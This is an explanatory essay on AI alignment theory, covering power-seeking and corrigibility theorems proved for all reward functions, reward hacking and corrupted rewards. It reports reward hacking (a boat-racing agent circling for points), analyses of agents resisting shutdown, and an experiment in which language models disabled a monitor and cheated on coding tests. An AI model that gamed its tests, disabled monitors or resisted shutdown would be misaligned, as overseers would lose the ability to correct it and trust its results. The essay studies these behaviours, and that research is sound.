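# Safety theorems about all reward functions, and systems built with only a few

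## Reward functions, attainable value and why theorems are proved for all of them

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state or action of an agent's environment. Reinforcement learning, one of the main ways of training AI systems, adjusts a program's behaviour until it collects high numbers, so the choice of reward function largely determines what the program does. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, researchers have proved safety results that hold for every reward function, or for every one in some very large class, but the systems they build use only a few. One line of work used thirty functions, drawn at random, and later used only one. It is often unclear how much of a guarantee about every function still applies to such a system.

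### States, policies and value

These results are usually proved for Markov decision processes (MDPs), a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty that dates from 1950s operations research. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a discount factor and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on that state and action. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*t*. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state.

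*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) begins with an MDP that has no reward function. Leaving it out lets us hold the environment fixed and ask what changes as the reward function varies.

A robot has to carry a parcel across a room with a vase in it. There are four states: Start, Corridor, Intact (parcel delivered, vase whole) and Broken (parcel delivered, vase in pieces). From Start, the robot can wait, take a shortcut that knocks over the vase and ends in Broken, or enter Corridor, which leads to Intact one step later. Once the robot reaches Intact or Broken, it never leaves. Every transition is certain, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One possible reward function gives 1 for each step the robot spends in Intact or Broken, and 0 elsewhere.

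The value of a fixed policy at a given state is the discounted reward that the agent expects to collect by following the policy from there. A robot that takes the corridor receives no reward at Start or in the Corridor and 1 per step from then on, so its value at Start is 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1. The shortcut's rewards begin one step sooner, so its value is 9. Turner and colleagues calculate this sum by first adding up the policy's discounted visits to each state, then multiplying by the rewards.

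| Policy at Start | Discounted visits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | Start 10 | 0 |
| Take the shortcut | Start 1, Broken 9 | 9 |
| Take the corridor | Start 1, Corridor 0.9, Intact 8.1 | 8.1 |

If **f** is the list of visits under policy π from state *s*, and **r** is the list of rewards, one per state, then

$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \mathbf{f}^{\pi,s} \cdot \mathbf{r}, \qquad V_R^{*}(s) = \max_{\pi} V_R^{\pi}(s).$$

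The quantity on the right is the attainable value, the most reward of a given kind that an agent could still collect from a state by acting optimally. It is also called optimal value or attainable utility. For the parcel robot, it is 9 at Start and 10 in either delivered state.

For a fixed policy, value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so a policy's value under a mixture of two reward functions is the same mixture of its values under each. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a tutorial on planning under uncertainty, bases its whole treatment of uncertain rewards on this linearity. Attainable value is not linear, because it takes a maximum over policies. For example, suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 only in Intact and another gives 1 only in Broken. Their attainable values at Start are 8.1 and 9, which average 8.55. But the half-and-half mixture of the two functions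 has an attainable value of only 4.5, because the robot can end up in only one of the two states.

Once the visits are known, scoring a fixed policy under a new reward function takes one more multiplication, but finding the attainable value under that function generally means solving a new planning problem.

### The reward that designers write and the one they want

The designers of the parcel robot presumably did not want the vase broken. But the function they wrote gives the same reward for both deliveries, and the shortcut is quicker, so a robot that optimizes the function perfectly will smash the vase to gain an extra 0.9 units of reward. Suppose the function they wanted gives 1 in Intact and −1 in Broken. This function, which would fully express what the designers want, is the true reward. Under it the corridor is still worth 8.1, but the shortcut is worth −9, which is worse than never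 delivering anything. The gap between the function that designers write and the one they want is called misspecification, and behaviour that scores well on the first and badly on the second is usually called reward hacking.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) treats specification as a game of many rounds, in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers supply a better one after noticing what went wrong. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place spoils one round, but a robot that breaks expensive equipment spoils every later round too, because no new reward function will bring the equipment back. If the parcel robot had only waited at Start, the designers could have swapped in the true reward and 8.1 would still have been attainable. From Broken, the attainable value of the true reward is −10.

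In a room with four states, the designers could have written the −1 themselves, but rewards for real tasks are harder to specify. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire and hit other boats, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish. The post concludes that it is often infeasible to capture exactly what one wants, so designers use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure.

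The problem remains after ten years of progress. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which the company's chatbots began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. One reward signal, meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, had scored answers with creature words above answers without them in 76.2 percent of the datasets that the company audited. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins, and the habit then spread to responses outside that setting. Nobody had wanted this or thought to write a reward function that ruled it out. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, argues that training measures are mostly stand-ins (user ratings for helpful conversation, passing tests for working code) and reports that the field has no solution that holds up as capabilities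 grow.

Two papers differ on whether designers could realistically close the gap by supplying more information. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accepts that a hand-written function rarely captures everything its designer wants, but proposes that a limited number of targeted corrections, learned from human preferences between pairs of behaviours, may be enough to restore near-optimal behaviour. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model a designer who holds a true reward *r*\* over outcomes and an agent that receives a proxy *r̂*. The mutual information between the two rewards measures how much the proxy reveals about the true one, and a fixed-length message that conveys the proxy must contain at least that many bits. They prove that, under their conditions, a safe proxy for a sufficiently capable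 agent would need an impractically large number of bits.

The conditions matter a lot here. The agent in the model knows its environment and maximizes the proxy exactly, which no trained system does, and Marklund and colleagues note that most recorded cases of reward hacking have been benign. Still, both works assume that designers won't write down the true reward in full, and that assumption seems safe.

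### Proving things for every reward function

If nobody can write down the true reward function, a safety result about one particular reward function is of limited use, because that function is almost certainly not the true one. A result that holds for every reward function also holds for the true one, so nobody has to identify it.

Such results exist, and some are simple. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove that an agent which keeps its starting state within reach thereby limits how far the attainable value of the true reward can fall. A bare version of the argument goes as follows. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose an action takes the agent from state *s* to a state *s′* from which it can certainly get back within *k* steps. From *s′* the agent can always go back and then act optimally, which earns it at least γ^*k*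 times the attainable value at *s*. Attainable value never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so

$$V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{*}(s') \;\le\; (1-\gamma^{k})\,V_R^{*}(s) \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; k.$$

The loss is at most *k* steps' worth of reward. The argument depends only on the range of *R*, not on what *R* rewards. An agent could satisfy the bound while representing only the reward function it was built to pursue.

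The premise fails in many environments because, as the same paper points out, the agent cannot keep its starting state within reach. The parcel robot is an extreme case. It cannot return from either Broken or Intact, so a robot required to keep its starting state reachable would never deliver the parcel. To allow the good irreversible change and prevent the bad one, a method needs some information about which states matter, and reward functions are the natural source.

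A more recent theorem of this kind concerns corrigibility, which means accepting changes, including shutdown, that people request through designated channels. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a procedure that takes an agent's goal, defined as its reward function and discount factor, and returns a corrigible version. Hudson proves that the procedure works for every "basic" goal, meaning one whose rewards do not depend on which goal the agent currently has. The corrigible version also loses no performance, provided that an action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent holds. An agent that valued keeping its current goal as an end in itself would not have a basic goal.

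A theorem about every reward function in a class applies to the true reward only if the true reward belongs to that class. The limit on the size of rewards in the previous argument is harmless, because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the best policies unchanged. Other restrictions exclude things that people might care about.

Turner's dissertation also relies on a looser version of this reasoning. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with the many objectives that involve a clean floor, and damaging a machine interferes with making any of its products. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a wide range of objectives will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, even if nobody has told it anything about that objective. Experience supports this to some extent, but the conclusion is weaker than one that always holds, and it depends on a range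 of other reward functions that somebody has to supply.

### From all of them to a few

In the parcel robot's environment, a reward function is a list of four real numbers, and there are uncountably many such lists. Rounding the values makes the number of functions finite, but that number grows quickly with the number of states. If each state could receive one of 101 values, from 0.00 to 1.00, these four states would have about 104 million reward functions. A hundred states would have more than 10³⁰, even if the only values were 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues remark in the paper on power-seeking that it is hard enough to compute an optimal policy for one reward function.

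A program that has to consult reward functions consults only a few. In some systems the designers pick them by hand, and in others the program picks them at random. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reports that even sampling a full reward function, which assigns a number to every combination of state and action, is often infeasible in large or continuous environments. For one small test environment, it used 1,000 sampled runs of a reference policy and compared the trained policies on 20 perturbed reward functions.

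Suppose the parcel robot must not reduce its attainable value for any reward function on a list. If every function on the list gives the same number to Intact and Broken, this rule does not distinguish between the two deliveries and so does not protect the vase, however many functions the list contains. Drawing the four numbers independently from a continuous range would almost surely give the two states different numbers, but the difference could be small, and Broken could get the higher number.

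Several approaches to AI safety face this restriction:

- Impact measures penalize an agent for changing what it could still achieve under a list of other reward functions, as in attainable utility preservation, the method behind the lists of thirty and of one.
- Under reward uncertainty the agent treats the true reward as unknown and weighs its actions against a set of candidates; in the off-switch game, a well-known model of this kind, the uncertainty gives the agent a reason to accept shutdown.
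- A reward-model ensemble replaces one learned reward function with several and combines their scores, though *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that every member can share the same failure.
- Robust optimization looks for the policy whose value is highest under the worst reward function in a given set, which leaves someone with the job of specifying the set.

In all of these, the true reward may well not be among the functions the program uses. The question is then what guarantee still holds for the true reward, and what the few functions would need to have in common with it for any guarantee to hold.

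## Where "for all" stands in a theorem, and how it differs from "almost all" and "most"

Two theorems can both begin "for every reward function" and still require very different systems. Let *A*(*R*) be an agent that someone builds from a single reward function *R*, and let *A*(𝓡) be an agent that takes in every function of a class 𝓡. Then compare

$$\text{outer: for every } R \in \mathcal{R},\ A(R) \text{ is safe}; \qquad \text{inner: } A(\mathcal{R}) \text{ is safe}.$$

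A result with an outer "for all" holds for the agent designers get from any function they choose. When the "for all" is inner, the result holds for an agent that consults the whole class of functions, and designers who can use only thirty will build a different agent.

### One goal in, one corrigible agent out

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns a goal into a version that accepts shutdown and other updates. Its theorem has an outer "for all", and the proof covers every basic goal, one at a time.

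In this example, the parcel robot's shortcut is closed, so the robot can only wait or take the Corridor. As it enters the Corridor, a shutdown signal from its designers arrives with probability one half. The robot can block the signal by pressing a button beside Start, which takes one step. Its original goal gives a reward of 1 for each step in Intact.

The transformation first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty. It then sets the discount factor to 0, so that only the immediate reward counts. The new reward for an action is the value the action would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused updates. The agent receives this reward whether or not it refuses, and gets a small bonus δ for accepting.

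| Choice at Start | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, refuse shutdown | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Button first, refuse shutdown | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Button first, accept shutdown | 7.29 | 7.29 + δ |
| Corridor, accept shutdown | 4.05 | 8.1 + δ |

Under the original goal the robot does best by refusing shutdown, and if the designers forbid refusal, it does best by pressing the button. After the transformation it does best by going straight down the corridor and accepting the signal. Because refusal is free, a robot that wanted to avoid shutdown would have no reason to pay for the button, and the bonus then tips the remaining choice towards acceptance. (Blocking the signal does have to cost something. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage a way of preventing updates that costs nothing.)

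None of this depends on what the goal rewards. If the designers put the 1 in another state, the numbers in the table would change, but the robot would still choose the same route and accept shutdown along the way. The robot uses only one goal, so an engineer who uses one reward function keeps the full guarantee. However, the theorem assumes exact action values, and in a complex environment the engineer has to estimate them with a trained network.

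The guarantee also holds for bad goals. Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected cheating. When the models had the plain goal of passing and knew that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4 percent of cases. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they did so in 1.0 percent. They still cheated on the tests about as often, in 92.2 percent of cases compared with 87.0 percent under the plain goal. A prompt that describes a goal only loosely represents the mathematical object in the theorem, but this pattern is what one would expect, because the transformation makes the agent accept correction and someone else still has to provide it.

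### When the agent has to consult every function

Suppose the shortcut is open again, the signal and the button are gone, and the robot again follows the rule that it must not lower the attainable value of any function on a list. If the list contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the attainable value of the true reward is guaranteed never to fall, because the true reward, rescaled if necessary, is on the list.

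The robot also never moves. One function in the class gives 1 in Start and 0 everywhere else. Its attainable value is 10 while the robot stays in Start and 0 once it leaves.

Suppose the designers reduce the class to the single function that gives 1 in Intact. The robot may now take the corridor, which raises the attainable value from 8.1 to 9, but not the shortcut, which lowers it to 0. If the designers instead use only the function that gives 1 in both delivered states, the robot may take either route. The theorem about the full class applies to neither of these agents, only to the one built with the full class, which never delivers anything.

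When a shorter list *F* replaces 𝓡, the theorem guarantees only that, for every function on the list, attainable value never falls. This gives no assurance about a true reward that isn't on the list, unless something connects it to the functions that are.

### Almost every reward function

Some theorems hold for almost every reward function. A reward function that assigns one reward to each of *n* states is a point in *n*-dimensional space. A property is generic if the functions that lack it form a set of measure zero, meaning they fill no volume in that space. A line in a plane has no area, and similarly the functions that satisfy an exact equation usually have no volume. For the parcel robot, "Intact and Broken get different rewards" is a generic property, because the exceptions all satisfy one equation.

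A finite list of points has no volume either. Given *N* functions, we can put each in a box of volume ε/*N*, for a total volume of ε, and ε can be as small as we like. So a theorem can hold for almost every reward function and still fail for every one that anybody has ever used.

These exceptions matter because people don't choose reward functions at random. People who write reward functions by hand tend to use zeros, ones and equal rewards, all of which produce exact equations. The parcel robot's designers gave 1 to both deliveries, which puts their function in the exceptional set. Of the four functions that reward exactly one state, the two that reward Start or Corridor are also in it, because they give both deliveries 0. Constant functions are exceptions to almost any generic property of interest.

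Random sampling avoids the problem in theory. If a program draws finitely many functions from a continuous distribution over the whole *n*-dimensional space, then with probability one, none of them falls in a given exceptional set. A real program draws from a grid, so ties happen. With 101 equally likely values per state, Intact and Broken get the same number about once in 101 draws.

A more serious problem is that the distribution may not cover the whole space. Suppose the program draws random weights for a few features, such as whether the robot has delivered the parcel and how far it has moved. If no feature distinguishes a whole vase from a broken one, every function it draws will give the two deliveries the same reward and so lie in the exceptional set, even though the weights are random and continuous.

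An almost-all theorem is much more useful when we can name the exceptions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers an agent that chooses between two situations. Each situation makes certain lotteries available, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If every lottery available in the poorer situation lies strictly inside the set available in the richer one, then the richer situation also contains every lottery made by shifting those probabilities slightly. Moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one in the poorer situation's best lottery therefore gives a lottery that is available in the richer situation and is better than every lottery in the poorer one.

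The argument works for every utility function except the constant ones, which assign all outcomes the same number. A designer can easily check that a function isn't constant, so the argument applies to a hand-picked function as well as to a random one. Its weak point is the premise about nested options. Tarsney acknowledges that most real choices close off some possibilities that the alternatives would have left open, so agents will rarely if ever face fully nested options.

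"Most" and "on average" are weaker claims than "for all", and neither has a definite meaning until someone chooses how to weight the reward functions. A claim about the average is about the mean of some quantity under a probability distribution over reward functions, while a claim about most functions is about how many fall on each side. The two can disagree. For example, an action that raises attainable value by 1 for nine functions out of ten and lowers it by 10 for the tenth is good for most of them but bad on average.

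### Counting permutations

The main "most" results in AI alignment are the power-seeking theorems. They formalize instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find some of the same means useful, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea in 2012. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Turner said that the work began as an attempt to understand attainable utility preservation. It wasn't clear why an agent that preserved its ability to pursue random goals would protect anything people care about.

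Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a single distribution over reward functions. They take a reward function and list all its permutations, which assign the same numbers to the states in different orders and together form the function's orbit. They then ask whether, ignoring ties, at least half of the functions in every orbit favour one action over another.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small example from Pac-Man. The player can die at once to a nearby ghost, or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. A utility function that assigns 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, in some order, has an orbit of six members.

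| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four members favour survival and two favour death. In any function that makes death best, swapping the ghost's number with either the cherry's or the apple's makes survival best. The swapped functions are all different from one another, so every function that favours death comes with two that favour survival.

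In general, let *A* and *B* be two sets of outcomes, and let *f*(*B* | θ) be the probability that the agent chooses something in *B* when its reward function is θ. If *n* permutations each turn every preference for *A* into a preference for *B*, and never produce the same function twice, then in every orbit

$$\bigl|\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta') > f(A\mid\theta')\}\bigr| \;\ge\; n\,\bigl|\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta') < f(A\mid\theta')\}\bigr|.$$

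"At least *n* times as many" compares the sizes of two groups of permutations of the same function. Each permutation counts once, and ties are left out of both groups. A constant function has only one permutation, which is a tie, so the inequality for its orbit is 0 ≥ 0. In the Pac-Man example, a function that rewards a single outcome has three permutations, which split two to one.

The statement has "for every" on the outside, since it covers every orbit, and "most" on the inside, so it doesn't determine whether a particular function belongs to the majority. Turner and colleagues remark that, in a room with a vase, optimal policies will tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because that would reduce the options available. The parcel robot shows that the designers' function can still be an exception. Their function gives 1 to two of the four states and 0 to the others, so its orbit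 has six members. With γ = 0.9, the robot's best plan leaves the vase whole under three of them and breaks it under two, including the one the designers wrote. Under the sixth, waiting and taking the shortcut are equally good.

If the designers had drawn their function from a distribution that treats the outcomes alike, the count would have given them a probability. In the Pac-Man example, the chance that one such draw makes the ghost the best outcome is at most 1 in 3, and the chance that three independent draws all do so is at most 1 in 27. There is no such bound for three functions that somebody chose by hand.

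The theorems get their name from a measure of power, which is an average. For a distribution 𝒟 of reward functions, the power of a state *s* is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[V_R^{*}(s)-R(s)\bigr].$$

Power is the mean attainable value, excluding the reward for the agent's current state and scaled to stay finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, power is 1/2 at a state the agent can never leave and 2/3 at a state from which it can settle in either of two states. Turner and colleagues prove that if one state's options include an exact copy of another's, once the states are relabelled, the first state has at least as much power for most permutations of any distribution with bounded rewards. Under somewhat stronger conditions, moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be optimal.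 Since these models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, far-sighted optimal agents tend to avoid it.

Seeking power is still not always optimal. In the interview, Turner imagined someone who can teleport to any place on Earth except one, and who could take an extra step to get an upgrade that adds the missing place. The upgrade increases the person's power, but for nearly every destination, going straight there is better.

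### Beyond optimal agents

Trained systems don't follow optimal policies, so we might not learn much about them from a theorem about optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli therefore drop the assumption of optimality. They call a decision-maker retargetable from *A* to *B* if permuting its parameters, such as its reward function, can turn every choice of *A* into a choice of *B*. In one of their examples, a decision-maker receives a number from 1 to 6, chooses death if the number is 1, and otherwise chooses survival. It doesn't optimize anything, but five of the six numbers lead to survival. The result doesn't apply to a decision-maker that chooses death whatever its parameters, because it isn't retargetable.

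Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple room by room. They ask whether the agent will have left the first room after 1,000 steps. Suppose the reward is an arbitrary function of the final screen and the agent maximizes it exactly. Then *n* is at least the number of possible final screens that require leaving the room, divided by the number that don't, rounded down. This ratio is very large because leaving the room makes many more combinations of scores, inventories and locations possible.

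Now suppose the reward depends on four weights, one for each kind of item that the player can collect, and a learning algorithm can explore three more rooms. If the agent stays in the first room because a key has a higher weight than a sword, swapping those two weights makes it leave. This yields only *n* = 1, so at least as many settings favour leaving as staying. Part of the drop comes from the less capable agent, but the smaller class of reward functions also lowers *n*, since four weights have at most 24 permutations. Even *n* = 1 fails for DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, because it never gets out of the first room, whatever the four weights are.

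Turner and Tadepalli also require the four weights to be positive and all different. They note that with equal weights, the learning algorithm's own biases would keep the agent in the first room. The theorem would not cover a design that gave every item one point, which seems a natural choice.

A larger class of functions can also remove the effect. Turner told AXRP that instrumental convergence disappears in a deterministic environment if utility functions can assign any number to any complete history of actions and observations, because equally many functions then favour each action. A claim about "most reward functions" is therefore incomplete without a definition of the class.

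Even within one class, two orbits can favour opposite actions when neither set of options contains a copy of the other. Tarsney constructs such a case, shown here with ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 3/12, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers the first option, because ruling out the worthless outcome gives an expected utility of 1, compared with 11/12 from the second. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless prefers the second, which gives 1/4, compared with 1/9 from the first. Permuting either utility function leaves the preference unchanged, so every function in the first agent's orbit favours the first option and every function in the second agent's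 orbit favours the second. Tarsney uses this case to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what a randomly generated agent is more likely to choose, unless we know more about how its goals arise.

### From most reward functions to one trained agent

In the abstract of his 2022 dissertation, Turner writes that the theorems suggest that, since most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". To get from most reward functions to the probable behaviour of one agent, we need at least the following premises:

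1. The agent's environment has the symmetries that the theorems require.
2. Permuting the reward function during training would redirect the trained agent accordingly.
3. Training was not much more likely to produce the permutations that accept correction than the ones that resist it.
4. Keeping its options open would lead this agent to act against people.

Whether an environment has the right symmetries depends partly on how the modeller divides it into states. If Pac-Man ends with the same "game over" screen however well the player does, a far-sighted agent that maximizes average reward has no general tendency to stay alive. Turner accepted this in the interview and instead suggested modelling agents that discount the future slightly.

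*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) turns the same dependence into an objection. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as ones in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most permutations favour entering it. Either designers can then make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as more or less the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour. This seems correct to me as a point about counting. The problem is the same as the earlier one with features, because the count depends on distinctions that the agent's actual goal may ignore.

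Turner and Tadepalli warn in a footnote that a reward function may not describe the goals of a trained agent. Rewards change the network during training, but they don't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. They speculate that different reward settings would instil different internal goals, which would be enough for their argument, but they don't prove it. Turner told AXRP in 2021 that the paper on optimal policies should not by itself change anyone's estimate of real-world risk much, since it assumes optimal behaviour and an agent that observes everything. Thorstad notes that most later theorems, including one by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about trained agents, build on the same model, and he expects many of the objections to apply to them too.

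The counting argument gives every permutation of a reward function the same weight, but nobody trains agents that way. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. That person could not easily have had those values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to commit a crime.

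The example shows that a count of permutations isn't a probability. Thorstad's further suggestion, that capable systems with reasonable training will probably learn to prefer shutdown to disempowering people, needs separate evidence. Part of the evidence given is that when GPT-4o was asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent does during a task. In Hudson's experiment, language models with an ordinary goal disabled their monitor in nearly three quarters of cases. That result covers only three models and one kind of task, but unlike a count over permutations, it measures behaviour under the goal the models actually had.

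Tarsney takes a middle position. Symmetric distributions represent ignorance about an agent's goals, and Tarsney doesn't argue that real training produces goals that are close to random. But someone worried about catastrophe doesn't need a large majority, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be reason enough for concern.

An agent can value its options without trying to take anyone else's. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality gives agents with randomly selected desires certain biases, including towards leaving less to chance and preserving their own desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but argues that disempowering people might close options off because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. There is also disagreement about the bias towards preserving desires.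 *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe works only if agents want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. Most people find money useful for almost everything they want, but few rob banks to get it. Tarsney finds that near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, would tempt most agents that maximize expected utility, unless their prospects were already very good or they stood to lose a lot by trying. In a world where many agents hold each other in check, the same theorems predict much less.

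*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the dispute about likelihood by not using a distribution over goals. It treats human override as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal is, and derives the direction of the agent's incentive from premises about persistence. This brings back something like an outer "for all", but the paper concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict what the agent will do. The incentive may be too small to outweigh whatever else the agent values.

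## Classes too large for any guarantee, and what is lost by cutting them down

A robot that must not lower the attainable value of any reward function never leaves Start, but it does no harm. In other settings, no useful guarantee holds for every function, and researchers can prove one only after excluding some functions.

### Rewards that could be wrong anywhere

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent whose observed rewards may differ from the true ones. The paper adds a corruption function *C* to the usual MDP. If the true reward in state *s* is *R*(*s*), the agent observes *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*)). In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, *C* turns every true reward into the maximum, 1, and elsewhere it may change nothing.

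The agent knows which class of environments it might be in, but not which member it faces. Everitt and colleagues measure its performance by regret, the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows the environment. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over the class 𝓜. If 𝓜 contains every true reward function and every corruption function, with rewards on an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1, then every policy π satisfies

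$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi'}\text{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi').$$

However clever its designers, no agent can do better than halve the worst-case regret of the worst agent.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Suppose the parcel robot acts for ten steps and observes a reward of 1 in Intact and 0 elsewhere. In one world these rewards are accurate. In the mirror world the true reward is 0 in Intact and 1 everywhere else, and the corruption swaps the two numbers. The robot observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends *n* steps in Intact on average, it earns *n* in the first world, where the best possible is 9, and 10 − *n* in the mirror world, where the best possible is 10. Its regret is therefore 9 − *n* in the first world and *n* in the mirror world. These add up to 9, so at least one of them is 4.5 or more.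 A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the corridor and waiting has an expected regret of exactly 4.5 in both worlds, while one that heads straight for the corridor has a regret of 9 in the mirror world.

Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a class with every possible corruption leaves no connection between observed and true rewards. They take it as a reason to state what the connection is. One of their assumptions is that the designers can name some safe states, such as the lab, where the observed reward is always right, and that at most *q* of the other states are corrupt. Another makes the environment easy: the agent can get from any state to any other, it can stay where it is, and high rewards are common. (The parcel robot's room fails this one, because the robot can't leave Intact or Broken.)

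Even with both assumptions, agents that use Bayesian reasoning to correct for the corruption can suffer nearly the maximum regret. Two remedies do better. The agent can learn about a state's reward from another source, such as stories, so that a fault in the shower doesn't affect all the evidence about the shower. Or it can choose at random among many highly rated options, which helps if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

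Everitt and colleagues also considered assuming that observed rewards are always within some small ε of the true ones, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. In the shower example, the observed reward is as high as it can be, while the true reward is small or zero.

### All policies, or a finite list of them

Cutting down the class of policies can also make room for a guarantee. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a policy can improve under a proxy reward function while getting worse under the true one. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

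$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi'),$$

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the policies' values under the two functions. A tie under either function doesn't count.

Some pairs are unhackable for dull reasons. A function that gives every policy the same value, which Skalse and colleagues call trivial, never reverses anything. Neither do two equivalent functions, which put all policies in the same order. Their first theorem is that if the set of policies contains an open set, there are no other unhackable pairs. An open set is roughly a region with volume, in which one can nudge the action probabilities in any direction and stay inside. The set of all stochastic policies contains one, and so does the set of policies within ε of optimal, for any ε above zero. (The paper's abstract states that one of the two functions must be constant. The theorem is slightly weaker, since it also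 allows equivalent pairs, such as a function and its double.)

Take the parcel robot's true reward, 1 in Intact and −1 in Broken, and a proxy that simply leaves out the −1.

| Policy at Start | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | −9 | 0 |
| Coin toss between corridor and shortcut | −0.45 | 4.05 |

Among the three deterministic policies, the proxy turns one strict preference into a tie but never reverses the true order, so the pair is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent. Adding the coin toss makes the pair hackable, because moving from waiting to the coin toss raises the proxy value and lowers the true one. Value is linear in a policy's discounted visits, so each reward function has a fixed direction of increase in the space of visits. Unless the two directions agree, some step raises value under one function and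 lowers it under the other, and in an open set that step can be made small enough to stay inside the set.

For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has a non-trivial, non-equivalent partner with which it is unhackable. The proof gradually changes the function and stops at the tie that must occur just before two policies would switch order. In the example, raising the reward for Broken from −1 leaves the order unchanged until the reward reaches 0, where waiting and the shortcut tie, and above 0 the shortcut beats waiting.

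The original theorem required only two policies with different visits, which is not enough. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies' lists of visits must not all lie on one line. A set of only two policies always fails this condition, because any two points lie on a line, and two non-trivial reward functions can only rank the pair the same way or in reverse. The same paper finds that finite sets offer no such general guarantee when the error is in the agent's model of its environment, because value isn't linear in the transition probabilities.

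A guarantee over very few policies can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that its corrected proxy and the true reward are unhackable relative to two policies: the best one under the corrected proxy and a reference policy. But the proof compares only those two, so it gives no guarantee about any other policy that training passes through.

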